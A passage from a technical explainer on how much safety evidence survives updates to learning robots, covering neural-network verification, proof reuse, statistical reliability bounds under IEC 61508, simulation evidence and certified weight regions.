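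A certificate that relies on such a proof also relies on the tool that produced it. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One had 955 such results, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. A false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers, so whether the extra 77 proofs are correct can't be determined from the scores alone.

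The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for a machine that changes often, because each update is another chance for the verifier to make an error. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a robot's processor rounds each result, so a network that only just meets its limit in the verifier's calculations might exceed it in operation.

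### Reusing the splits of an old proof

When a network the size of those in ACAS Xu is updated, the simplest option is now to run the whole proof again. Proofs for larger networks and harder properties can take minutes or hours, and engineers may have hundreds of properties to check. Incremental verification shortens this work by reusing information from the old proof.

Ugare and colleagues reuse the record of how the verifier split the problem. In the speed example, the proof for w = 2.6 needed three bound calculations, one for the whole range and one for each of the two cases. If retraining raises w to 2.8, the verifier can skip the calculation for the whole range and start with the two cases, which give maximum speeds of 0.28 and 0.46. The verifier still checks the new weight in every case, so the new proof is as strong as one made from scratch. If a bound had failed, the verifier would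 have split that case further or found a counterexample.

Their tool, IVAN, also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds and prioritizes the kinds of split that helped most. On a small demonstration network, a fresh proof took nine bound calculations. Starting from the old splits reduced this to five, and removing an ineffective split reduced it to three.

The main trials used quantised networks, whose weights had been rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers to make the networks faster. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a conventional verifier on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. In the best case, it cut a proof from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Properties that were already easy to prove took slightly longer. The same can happen in the speed example. When w = 2.4, the bound over the whole range is 0.48, so a fresh proof takes one calculation, while reusing the old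 splits takes two.

The benefit also shrinks as the changed network differs more from the original. Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10% in five networks. At 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as verifying the changed network from scratch. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five, and on one it took almost twice as long. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes usually caused by quantisation (rounding the weights) or fine-tuning (brief further training), but these trials did not include networks that had continued to learn. Unlike quantisation, learning is meant to change a network's behaviour, so the reported speed-ups may not carry over to a robot that has learned a new task.

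For one kind of update, they calculate how much change the old splits can absorb. Suppose that only the last layer changes and that the requirement has the form CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y is the output and C is a list of fixed coefficients. The old splits are enough to reach the same verdict if

‖E‖ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

Here E is the change in the last layer's weights, LB is the lower bound the old proof established for CᵀY, and η is the maximum size of the previous layer's output. The double bars denote size, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares. In the speed example with w = 2, the margin below the limit is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and η is √(0.4² + 0.1²), or about 0.41. The two output weights, +1 and −1, can therefore change by a combined 0.24 before the old proof might fail. A narrower margin or larger internal values would allow less change.

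### Reusing the bounds

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes a method that reuses part of the old proof. The old proof supplies a set of possible values for each layer, and the last set lies within the safe outputs. After an update, the verifier checks separately whether each new layer maps every value in the previous set into its own stored set. If every layer passes, the whole network still meets its requirement. Because each check covers a single layer, the work can be split across many computers.

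In the speed example, suppose the old proof had stored a bound of 0.5 for the first unit instead of the tighter 0.4. The proof would still establish the speed limit. An update to w = 2.4 gives a maximum of 0.48, which is within the stored bound, so the rest of the proof still holds. An update to 2.6 gives 0.52 and fails the check, although the robot still obeys its limit, so a failed check means only that engineers need a fuller analysis. Engineers who want to reuse a proof should therefore store bounds with some slack.

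A network may also need new evidence when its weights stay the same, because a robot can meet inputs outside the range that the original proof covered. Cheng and Yan call this domain enlargement. In their example, two inputs each range from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic gives one internal unit an upper bound of 12. Raising the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1 raises that bound to 12.4, which exceeds the stored bound. But an exact calculation of that small part of the network shows that the unit's true maximum is 6.2. Because this is below 12, the rest of the original proof still applies.

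A Lipschitz constant ℓ offers another shortcut because it limits how quickly the output can change: |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ℓ|x₁ − x₂|. If every new input lies within a distance κ of an old one, every new output lies within ℓκ of an old one. With ℓ = 100 and κ = 0.02, an output range of 1 to 8 grows to at most −1 to 10. If the safe range is −10 to 10, this proves that the new outputs are safe. The constant applies to only one set of weights, so engineers would have to calculate or bound it again after retraining.

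Cheng and Yan tested their methods on a one-tenth-scale car that steered by camera. In the best case, the new proof took 0.16% of the time the original took. They intended the methods for fine-tuning that barely changes the weights.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to prepare for updates by replacing each weight with an interval. If the weight w can be anything from 0 to 2.5, the interval bound on the robot's speed is 0.5, so one proof covers every value of w in that interval. A wider interval allows larger updates but loosens the bound, and this proof fails beyond 2.5. The interval from 0 to 2.5 is a simple certified parameter region, which a later section covers in detail.

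### Old results that an update can invalidate

Some verification results can be reused only while the network's weights stay fixed. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the combinations of active and inactive units that the verifier has ruled out. Later searches can skip those combinations, and ran up to 1.9 times as fast as a result. This reuse is proven sound only when the network is the same and the new question is at least as narrow as the old one.

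In the speed example with w = 2.6, the verifier rules out any speed above 0.5 while the second unit is active. If an engineer reused that result for w = 3.2, the verifier would skip the only case that contains a violation and wrongly approve the network.

Other researchers save whole regions of values inside the network, which *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls proof templates. Once the verifier has shown that every value in a template leads to a safe output, it can stop as soon as the bounds for a new input fall inside the template. In a 2022 paper on proof transfer, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic adapted templates for reuse on a modified network. Ugare and colleagues explain that this method is limited to certain changes to an image, such as an altered patch or a geometric distortion, and to incomplete verifiers, which may fail to reach an answer. IVAN was designed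 to remove both restrictions.

More recent results suggest that templates save less time than you would expect from their high match rates. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that careless reuse can slow verification down. Its method, FastCert, chooses templates by their measured performance. On one network for handwritten digits, templates covered 92% of the queries, but verification was only 1.4 times as fast overall, partly because the verifier still has to calculate bounds up to the template's layer.

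Savings of this size help more with weekly fleet updates than with on-board learning, where the full proof would already have to be very fast.

### Proving the loop as well as the network

A speed limit constrains the network's output, but its purpose is to keep the robot from hitting anyone. Tran and Xiang explain that requirements for a complete control system usually concern physical states, such as distance, which depend on both the network and the machine's dynamics. The network and machine form a closed loop, in which the network reads the state and issues a command, the machine moves, and the movement changes what the network reads next.

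The robot with w = 2 never exceeds the speed limit, but whether it hits a person can depend on how often it recalculates its speed, even when the network and the proof about it stay the same. Suppose the robot is driving towards a stationary person and holds each speed for a fixed time before calculating the next. At a distance of 0.1, the network gives a speed of 0.2. If the robot holds that speed for 0.6 time units, it travels 0.12 and hits the person. If it recalculates every 0.25 units, it travels only 0.05, and each later step halves the remaining distance.

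Conversely, with w = 3.2 and a step of 0.25 units, the robot breaks the speed limit but never reaches the person, because each step covers at most 80% of the remaining distance. A proof about the network alone can therefore be too weak to rule out a collision or stricter than necessary.

Closed-loop reachability analyses the whole system. The engineer starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give, and uses the equations of motion to bound where those commands could take the machine. The resulting set of states is the starting set for the next step. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

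Errors accumulate easily. With w = 2, simple intervals put the distance between 0 and 0.2 and the speed between −0.1 and 0.4. After a step of 0.25 units, the new distance appears to lie between −0.1 and 0.225. A negative distance would mean a collision, but it results only from combining the smallest distance with the highest speed, which never occur together. The next step would start from this enlarged set and widen it further. Better tools keep track of how speed depends on distance, but they need more computation. For drones, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, calculate possible movements over typically 5 to 20 seconds. They consider this too slow to do in flight, so they propose preparing lookup tables beforehand.

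Engineers can sometimes avoid following the system step by step by looking for a set of safe states that the system can never leave once inside. One 2026 competition benchmark checks proposed sets for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 of its cases; six of the sets had the required properties and six did not. The drone benchmark in the table above checks a related kind of stability, but it replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained only to approximate them. A proof about that system does not show how closely the real drone behaves like the approximation.

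After retraining, engineers may not need to repeat the analysis of the whole loop. With a time step of 0.25 units, the robot cannot hit a stationary person as long as its speed v is less than 4d at every distance d. If the loop proof assumes nothing else about the network, the assume-guarantee rule from the previous section applies, and the engineers need to check only that the network still meets this condition with its new weights.

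### Why camera networks often lack a provable requirement

All of these methods need a precise set of inputs, such as every d from 0 to 0.2, and a precise statement of what the output should be. "Every image that shows a person" is not precise enough, because nobody has a formula that separates those images from all others. If engineers had one, they could use it to detect people and would not need the network. Baheri and colleagues add that a learned system's behaviour depends largely on its training data, so inspecting the software reveals little about what the system is meant to do.

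Researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take an image with a known label and show that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. This property is precise, and the competition includes many examples of it. But each proof covers only the chosen image and slight variations of it, and a robot will rarely see that image again.

The competition's camera-movement benchmark shows how small those surroundings can be. It uses simulated views of indoor objects to test whether a network gives the same label when the camera moves slightly. The example movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A robot on an uneven floor moves its camera much further than that with every turn of its wheels. The best tools proved 93 of 100 such properties and found six violations, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. In the traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved any property,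 and the winner found small pixel changes that violated 36 of 45.

A more ambitious approach is to model how images arise. One benchmark does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera, much like the one in the previous section. It joins the controller to a second network that generates a runway image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two values that stand for variations in the surroundings. The verifier then has to consider only ranges of these four numbers, and nine tools settled all 60 checks. The resulting proofs cover every image the generator can produce from those ranges, but they include a wet taxiway, a shadow or a dirty lens only if the generator reproduces it. Showing that it does so accurately requires comparison with real images.

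A maker that retrains a camera network can rerun the robustness proofs for its stored images and, if it has a generator, the proofs that rely on the generator. Neither kind of proof establishes that the network recognises people in general. Evidence for that comes mainly from statistical tests on recorded images, and those tests were run on the old network.

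## How much test experience survives an update?

When engineers cannot prove a property, they usually rely on a record of operation. They run the machine for a long time, count its dangerous failures (those that could lead to harm, such as driving on when a person is in the way) and estimate how often it might fail in future. The record applies only to the version that was running at the time.

### What a clean record shows

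Suppose that a robot fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). A robot with a high rate could still pass by luck, so an assessor chooses a confidence level C and finds the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−λt) = 1 − C, which gives λ = −ln(1 − C)/t

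If the robot completes t hours of testing without failure, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/t per hour, or with 99% confidence that it is no higher than about 4.6/t. A single failure during the test would raise the 99% bound to 6.6/t.

The formula is easy to misuse. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists its conditions, including that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in later use and that no failure goes undetected. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A long record without failures in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

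It is also doubtful that a fleet's test hours are independent. A thousand robots in one building all use the same corridors, so their combined hours provide less information than the same number of independent hours would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the reliability calculation.

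### Failure-rate bands and software

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It grades each safety function (a function meant to prevent or reduce harm) by a safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that operates continuously, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failure rates. The table gives the upper limit of each band, Ladkin's figures for the failure-free hours that would demonstrate it, and the time 1,000 robots running all day would take to accumulate those hours.

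| Level | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | Time for 1,000 robots, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 19 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 192 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 5.3 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 53 years |

The bands suit hardware that wears out. Relays of one type fail at different times, so engineers can measure a sample and predict the rest. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* explains that a program either meets its specification or does not, and that its errors look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Its failure rate therefore depends on where people use it, and every copy has the same faults.

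IEC 61508 classes software failures as systematic and applies its numerical limits to random failures of the whole safety function, which always includes some hardware. The software takes on the function's safety integrity level (SIL), but the standard asks the maker to follow recommended development methods and does not require a demonstrated failure rate. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that the software must inherit a reliability requirement too, though they know of very few cases where anyone has adequately demonstrated one to an assessor. The label "SIL 2 software" therefore usually describes how developers worked, and a maker cannot use it as evidence that a retrained network fails less than once in a million hours.

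### A fleet that changes every night

A fleet of 1,000 inspection robots collects 24,000 hours of experience a day. If the maker leaves the software alone for 192 days and no robot fails dangerously, the record supports a rate of at most one failure in a million hours. More frequent changes leave less time for each version:

| How often the software changes | Clean hours on one version | Highest rate consistent with the record, 99% |
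|---|---|---|
| Every 192 days | 4.6 million | 1 in 1 million per hour |
| Every week | 168,000 | 2.7 in 100,000 per hour |
| Every night, same version for all | 24,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 per hour |
| Every night, each robot learns separately | 24 | 0.19 per hour |

The last figure is about one dangerous failure every five hours. The robots may be far safer than that, but a day's experience cannot show it. To support a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours in a single day, the maker would need about 192,000 robots running the same version. Even then, the maker would finish collecting the evidence just as the next version was about to replace the one tested.

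Adding together the test days of different versions supports only an average failure rate across those versions. If 192 nightly versions each run for a day and none fails, the combined record supports an average rate of one in a million per hour. But the average would be the same if 191 versions were perfect and one failed at a rate of 1.9 in 10,000 per hour. The combined record also doesn't cover tonight's version.

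### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires, even for software that never changes. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

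Butler and Finelli also examine two possible ways to shorten testing. The first is to use a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's improvement as programmers remove bugs and then extends it. In one experiment, removing six bugs brought a program's failure probability down to 0.0008 per input. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run tests faster than real time, which helps only when a system receives inputs rarely. A flight controller handles ten or more a second.

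Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t failure-free hours should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to another s failure-free hours. The chance of another t failure-free hours is therefore 50%, so anyone who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had strong grounds for confidence.

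They write that most reliability growth models assume each fix works, but a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time. In some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. This matters for a robot that learns on board because it changes its software far more often than a programmer would.

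Testing can still be useful for robots despite these arguments. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million hours takes a thousandth of the test hours needed for one in a billion, and a large fleet with a frozen model could do it in months. This is harder for cars. Demonstrating a rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles at 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 vehicles, according to a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, cited in Strigini (2021).

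### How much credit a replacement can inherit

According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, IEC 61508 accepts past experience only for an identical system in identical conditions. That means starting from zero after every update, which seems wasteful if the new version is nearly the same as the old one. Salako and colleagues think the old record is still relevant, though less so, and that it is hard to say how much less.

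In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a few beliefs that evidence can support, and the method calculates the worst result across every probability distribution consistent with them. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act, such as an emergency stop) and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Both systems do the same job in the same surroundings, and test demands are independent and representative.

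Before the new system is tested, both beliefs are true with a probability of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. In the worst case, the system fails on 0.001 of demands if both are true and on every demand otherwise. The expected failure probability is then 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.11, which is far too high for a safety function. After ten demands without a failure, this worst-case figure falls to 0.005, because a system that always failed would not have passed them. After 1,000, it is 0.00104. More testing cannot reduce it below 0.001, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that.

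The assessor can remove this floor by giving some probability to the old system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a short shutdown program but is hard to defend for a network known to misread some images. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the full distribution of the old system's failure probability as the starting belief about the new one. This seemingly cautious choice gives optimistic results even if the new system is certain to be better.

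A longer record on the old version helps only up to a point. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, study cases where an assessor believes a change is probably an improvement, no matter how safe the old version was. With unlimited clean experience of the old version and none of the new, worst-case confidence that the new version meets its target equals the assessor's confidence in the improvement. If the assessor is 90% confident in the improvement, more clean hours on the old version cannot raise that worst-case confidence above 90%.

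Under a weaker assumption, more failure-free experience with the old system can even lower confidence in the new one. Suppose the assessor knows only that systems of the new type are usually at least as safe as systems of the old type. In one example, confidence in the new system starts to fall after about 500 million failure-free demands on the old one, because the old system then looks so good that the new one is more likely to be worse.

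How much test experience survives therefore depends on the grounds for believing that an update did no harm. Salako, Strigini and Zhao suggest that these could be that the update repaired a bug or added an independent monitor, with the remaining doubt based on how often similar changes have made a system worse. Retraining offers weaker grounds, since the robot arms lost old skills while learning new ones. Doubt also accumulates across updates. If an assessor is 90% sure that each nightly update did no harm, the confidence that none of seven updates made the robot worse could be as low as 30%.

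The newest numerical result is for an easier problem, where the vehicle stays the same and only its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and must now drive in summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 safely completed winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

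*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes releasing a new type of vehicle in stages and extending its operation as safe experience accumulates. Before the first stage, makers need to be confident only that a few vehicles will operate safely for a short period. This suits occasional releases better than nightly ones, which would restart at the smallest stage every day.

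All these calculations depend on good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs that count failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A fleet that keeps learning must also record which version was running when, because assessors otherwise can't tell which operating hours count as evidence.

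### Rerunning the old tests

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests on a new version. It is quick and would have exposed the robot arm's lost skills if the maker had kept a test for each one. It can also provide statistical evidence. Suppose the maker stores 4,600 emergency-stop situations, drawn at random from real operation, and never trains on them. If a new version handles all of them correctly, the maker can use the failure-free formula to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per demand.

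This works only while the stored cases remain independent of the network. If engineers repeatedly adjust the network until it passes, it may perform better on those cases than on new ones. A set that represented last year's buildings may also miss hazards that have appeared since.

Recordings also do not show what would happen after the new version acts differently from the old one, for example by driving on where the old robot stopped. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same difficulty with a car's safety monitor, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the missing events, usually with a simulator.

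### What simulated hours are worth

Simulation can produce experience at almost any scale. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). If a simulator ran 100 times faster than real time, 1,920 copies could give a new robot version 4.6 million hours of simulated experience in a day.

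The failure-free formula would then bound the robot's failure rate in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that every simulator differs from the real world through many small gaps, one for each physical effect it reproduces badly. More simulated hours do not close any of these gaps. If the simulator has no wet floors, even a billion failure-free hours in it would not show how the robot behaves on one.

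Simulation is more convincing for finding failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for the conditions in which simulated robot arms fail to pick up and place objects, and treats the failure boundaries it finds as valid only for the simulator. Earlier work suggests that the same factors tend to cause failure in reality, though at different thresholds, so engineers can use simulated failures to decide which real tests to run. Combining results from several simulators is harder. Baheri and colleagues say that no rigorous method yet exists for drawing safety conclusions from a mixture of fast, simplified simulators and slow, realistic ones.

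Engineers can make simulated results count for more by measuring how far the simulator differs from the real machine. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the difference between the simulator's prediction and the machine's next state, for every state and command in a given range and with a stated confidence. Engineers can then require the simulated robot to stay safe by a larger margin to allow for this difference. The limit describes the machine and the simulator, so in principle it could remain valid when the controller learns. It would have to be measured again if the tyres wore down, and it does not cover people who behave unlike the simulated ones.

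Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid relying on the simulator for safety evidence at all. Their method, Dejavu, trains a new policy in simulation but tests it on data from the real machine:

1. The current policy, which is already known to be safe, continues to operate and records its actions and any safety costs.
2. The method gives each recorded action a weight equal to the new policy's probability of choosing it divided by the current policy's. If the current policy slows down half the time in some situation and the new one would do so 80% of the time, slowing down gets a weight of 1.6.
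3. Multiplying the weights along each run gives an estimate of what the new policy would have cost, with an upper bound.
4. The new policy takes over only if the bound is within the safety limit. Otherwise the current policy collects more data or the method tries another candidate.

Each test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck, so Tangri and Calliess divide one error budget among all the tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test may use half of the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than the whole budget, so if it is 1%, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 1%. With a poor simulator, the tests need more data, but the guarantee still holds.

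The guarantee holds only if the first policy is safe, the costs and combined weights have known upper limits, and nobody trains or chooses a candidate using data from the policy it would replace. The current policy must also sometimes take the actions the new policy would take, because weighting can't recover the results of an action that never occurred. "Safe" here means that the average cost per run is within a limit, which may be much less demanding than a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

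Dejavu also needs new data for each policy it accepts. It can reuse data from the current policy to evaluate several candidates, but once it accepts one, it discards that data and starts collecting again. Even if the recorded runs contain no safety costs, the upper bound shrinks no faster than the failure-free formula allows when runs replace hours, and the limit on the weights makes the bound larger. Showing very low failure rates every night would still require an enormous fleet of robots.

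## Can learning be confined to changes proved safe in advance?

Re-verification and retesting both have to start again with every new version of the robot. Engineers can avoid this by proving a property for a range of parameter values before learning begins, and then keeping the learned values inside that range. The proof then covers every version that learning can produce.

### Clipping a single weight

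In the speed example, the robot must not exceed a speed of 0.5 when the distance d to the nearest person is 0.2 or less. The range from 0 to 2.5 for the weight w was already certified using interval arithmetic. Engineers can keep w in this range by clipping, in which a line of code runs after each training step and moves any value outside the range to the nearest endpoint.

| w proposed by training | True maximum speed | w after clipping | Effect |
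|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 2.4 | The change goes through |
| 2.6 | 0.42 | 2.5 | The robot gives up a safe change |
| 3.2 | 0.54 | 2.5 | Clipping prevents an unsafe change |

The code treats the last two rows alike because it checks only whether w is in the range. An exact calculation would put the limit at w = 3, so interval arithmetic excludes a sixth of the safe values. If a new task needs a speed of 0.45 at d = 0.2, the robot needs w = 2.75, which it can never reach even though that value is safe.

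The same range also rules out a collision in the closed loop. With w at most 2.5, the speed never exceeds 2.5d, which is below the 4d limit that protects a stationary person when the robot recalculates every 0.25 time units. If the robot recalculated every 0.5 units, the limit would fall to 2d and the certified range would have to shrink.

### Certifying a region for a whole network

A real network has thousands or millions of weights, and the region becomes a box with a lower and an upper limit for each. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a certified region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of parameter values that contains the current θ and satisfies

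E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ is the network's error on an input x whose correct answer is y, E is the average over all inputs the task could produce, and δ is the highest acceptable average. In the paper's trials, φ is one minus the accuracy, so δ = 0.1 means that every network in the region answers at least 90% of inputs correctly.

The definition does not depend on the new training data or the training method, so the guarantee holds even if the robot learns from corrupted data, as long as the code moves the result back into T. But the guarantee covers only average performance. A region with δ = 0.1 could contain a network that makes all its errors in emergencies, so a maker would need a separate requirement for emergencies, such as a speed limit that holds for every input.

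Finding the largest possible region is intractable, so the method searches only among boxes. It runs each example through the network with intervals in place of weights, which takes at most four times as long as an ordinary calculation and gives the worst error that any network in the box could make on that example. It then looks for the box widths α and the penalty λ that balance

L(α, λ) = size of the box + λ × (δ − average worst-case error)

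The program alternates between adjusting the box to increase L and updating λ, which it raises if the box breaks the limit and lowers if there is room to spare. Because this search can end slightly outside the limit, a final calculation checks the finished box and issues the certificate.

The largest box is not always the most useful. Suppose that training could also change a factor k in the speed example, so that v = ReLU(w·d) − k·ReLU(d − 0.1). The interval bound on the speed is the same for every k ≥ 0, so a program could widen the range of k without limit. But a larger k only slows the robot, which doesn't help if the next task requires more speed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw a similar effect in their search, where the boxes that allowed the best later learning appeared early and further growth mostly widened the ranges of weights that hardly mattered. They therefore save boxes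 during the search and use whichever suits the new task.

The definition concerns every input the task could produce, but engineers have only N examples. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies a correction. To claim the limit δ with confidence 1 − β, they need

average worst-case error on the examples ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For 95% confidence and 1,000 examples, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a limit of 10% requires a measured worst case of at most 6.1%. With 100 examples, the correction is 12.2 points, which exceeds the limit, so no network could pass. Engineers must keep the examples out of training and draw them independently, so they can't fill the set with hard cases.

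This correction is too coarse for the failure rates in safety standards. For a limit of one error in a million, any network would need at least about 1.5 trillion examples to pass. The failure-free formula from the previous section would require about 3 million, provided the worst-case calculation found no possible error on any of them.

### Adding tasks to the same network

A robot that learns several tasks in turn needs a region for each, and its parameters must stay where all the regions overlap. If the regions are boxes, the overlap is easy to calculate, because each weight's range runs from the highest of its lower limits to the lowest of its upper limits. Suppose the robot must also drive at 0.1 or faster at d = 0.2 to reach its charger. That requires 0.2w − 0.1 ≥ 0.1, or w ≥ 1, so w must stay between 1 and 2.5 to meet both this requirement and the speed limit.

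The overlap can only shrink as tasks accumulate. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, InterContiNet, that works this way. It trains the network inside the box left by the last task, draws the widest new box that fits around the result, and narrows it until the share of training examples answered correctly everywhere in the box reaches a threshold. In one trial the network scored 95.3% on its first task. With the threshold set at 95% of that score, its accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5%, whatever it learned next.

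InterContiNet was tested on handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. When the network was given the pair each image belonged to, its average accuracy after all five tasks was 98.9%, compared with 97.0% for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. When the network had to tell all ten digits apart, InterContiNet scored 40.7% and EWC 18.9%, while a network trained on all the digits at once scored 98.5%. The guarantee therefore did not reduce accuracy below EWC's, but both methods fell far short of training on all the digits at once in the harder test.

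Wołczyk and colleagues calculated their guarantees on the training data and did not correct them for new inputs. They acknowledge that a long series of tasks could shrink the box to nothing, although their network was still learning after 20 tasks. They also had to leave out batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can predict those averages.

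### How much room is left for learning

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their larger boxes with InterContiNet, EWC, plain training and learning without forgetting, which keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's. On the digit tasks, the larger boxes gave accuracy competitive with the other methods, and InterContiNet's boxes were prone to collapse. Training on two tasks with the larger boxes took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for plain training.

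A further trial measured how much a network could learn inside its region. After learning one pair of digits, it reached an accuracy of only 20% on the next pair. The researchers then tried freezing some weights, so that the search for a region could concentrate on the rest:

| How the researchers chose which weights to freeze | Best accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|
| None frozen | 20% |
| By importance to the first task | 39% |
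| By importance to the second task, using a sample of its data | 73% |

The best result required freezing 82.5% of the weights. With 95% frozen, accuracy fell to 7% or less. A maker planning an upload may well have a sample of the new data, but a robot that learns on board usually encounters a task before anyone has data on it. If the maker can keep old data, it can also compute a new region around the updated network, which allows some further changes to the weights.

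Deep networks are also difficult because interval bounds widen as they pass through the layers, so a small range in an early layer produces a large range at the output. The early layers may end up almost frozen as a result. The larger trials avoided this by changing only the end of the network. For colour photographs, the team trained an 18-layer network on the first task and then updated only its final part. For hate speech, they trained a single layer on top of a frozen language model and then updated that layer on five other collections of text. The guarantees for the original task were substantial, though keeping them sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one. A robot arm that has to learn to see a new kind of object may need changes in the layers that these trials left unchanged.

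### SafeAdapt: a region for a policy that acts

A classifier's examples stay the same when its weights change, but a robot that behaves differently also reaches different situations. A region certified on situations that the old policy met might not cover those that the new one meets. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, solve this for small worlds by listing every situation in which a wrong choice is possible. Their method, SafeAdapt, works as follows:

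1. An engineer writes a function U(s, a) that equals 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise.
2. A program lists the safety-critical states, in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions in each.
3. Starting from a policy that is already safe in all these states, the method computes a large box of weights around it, inside which every policy prefers a safe action in every listed state.
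4. The robot trains on its new task with any gradient-based algorithm. After each step, the code clips every weight to its limits.

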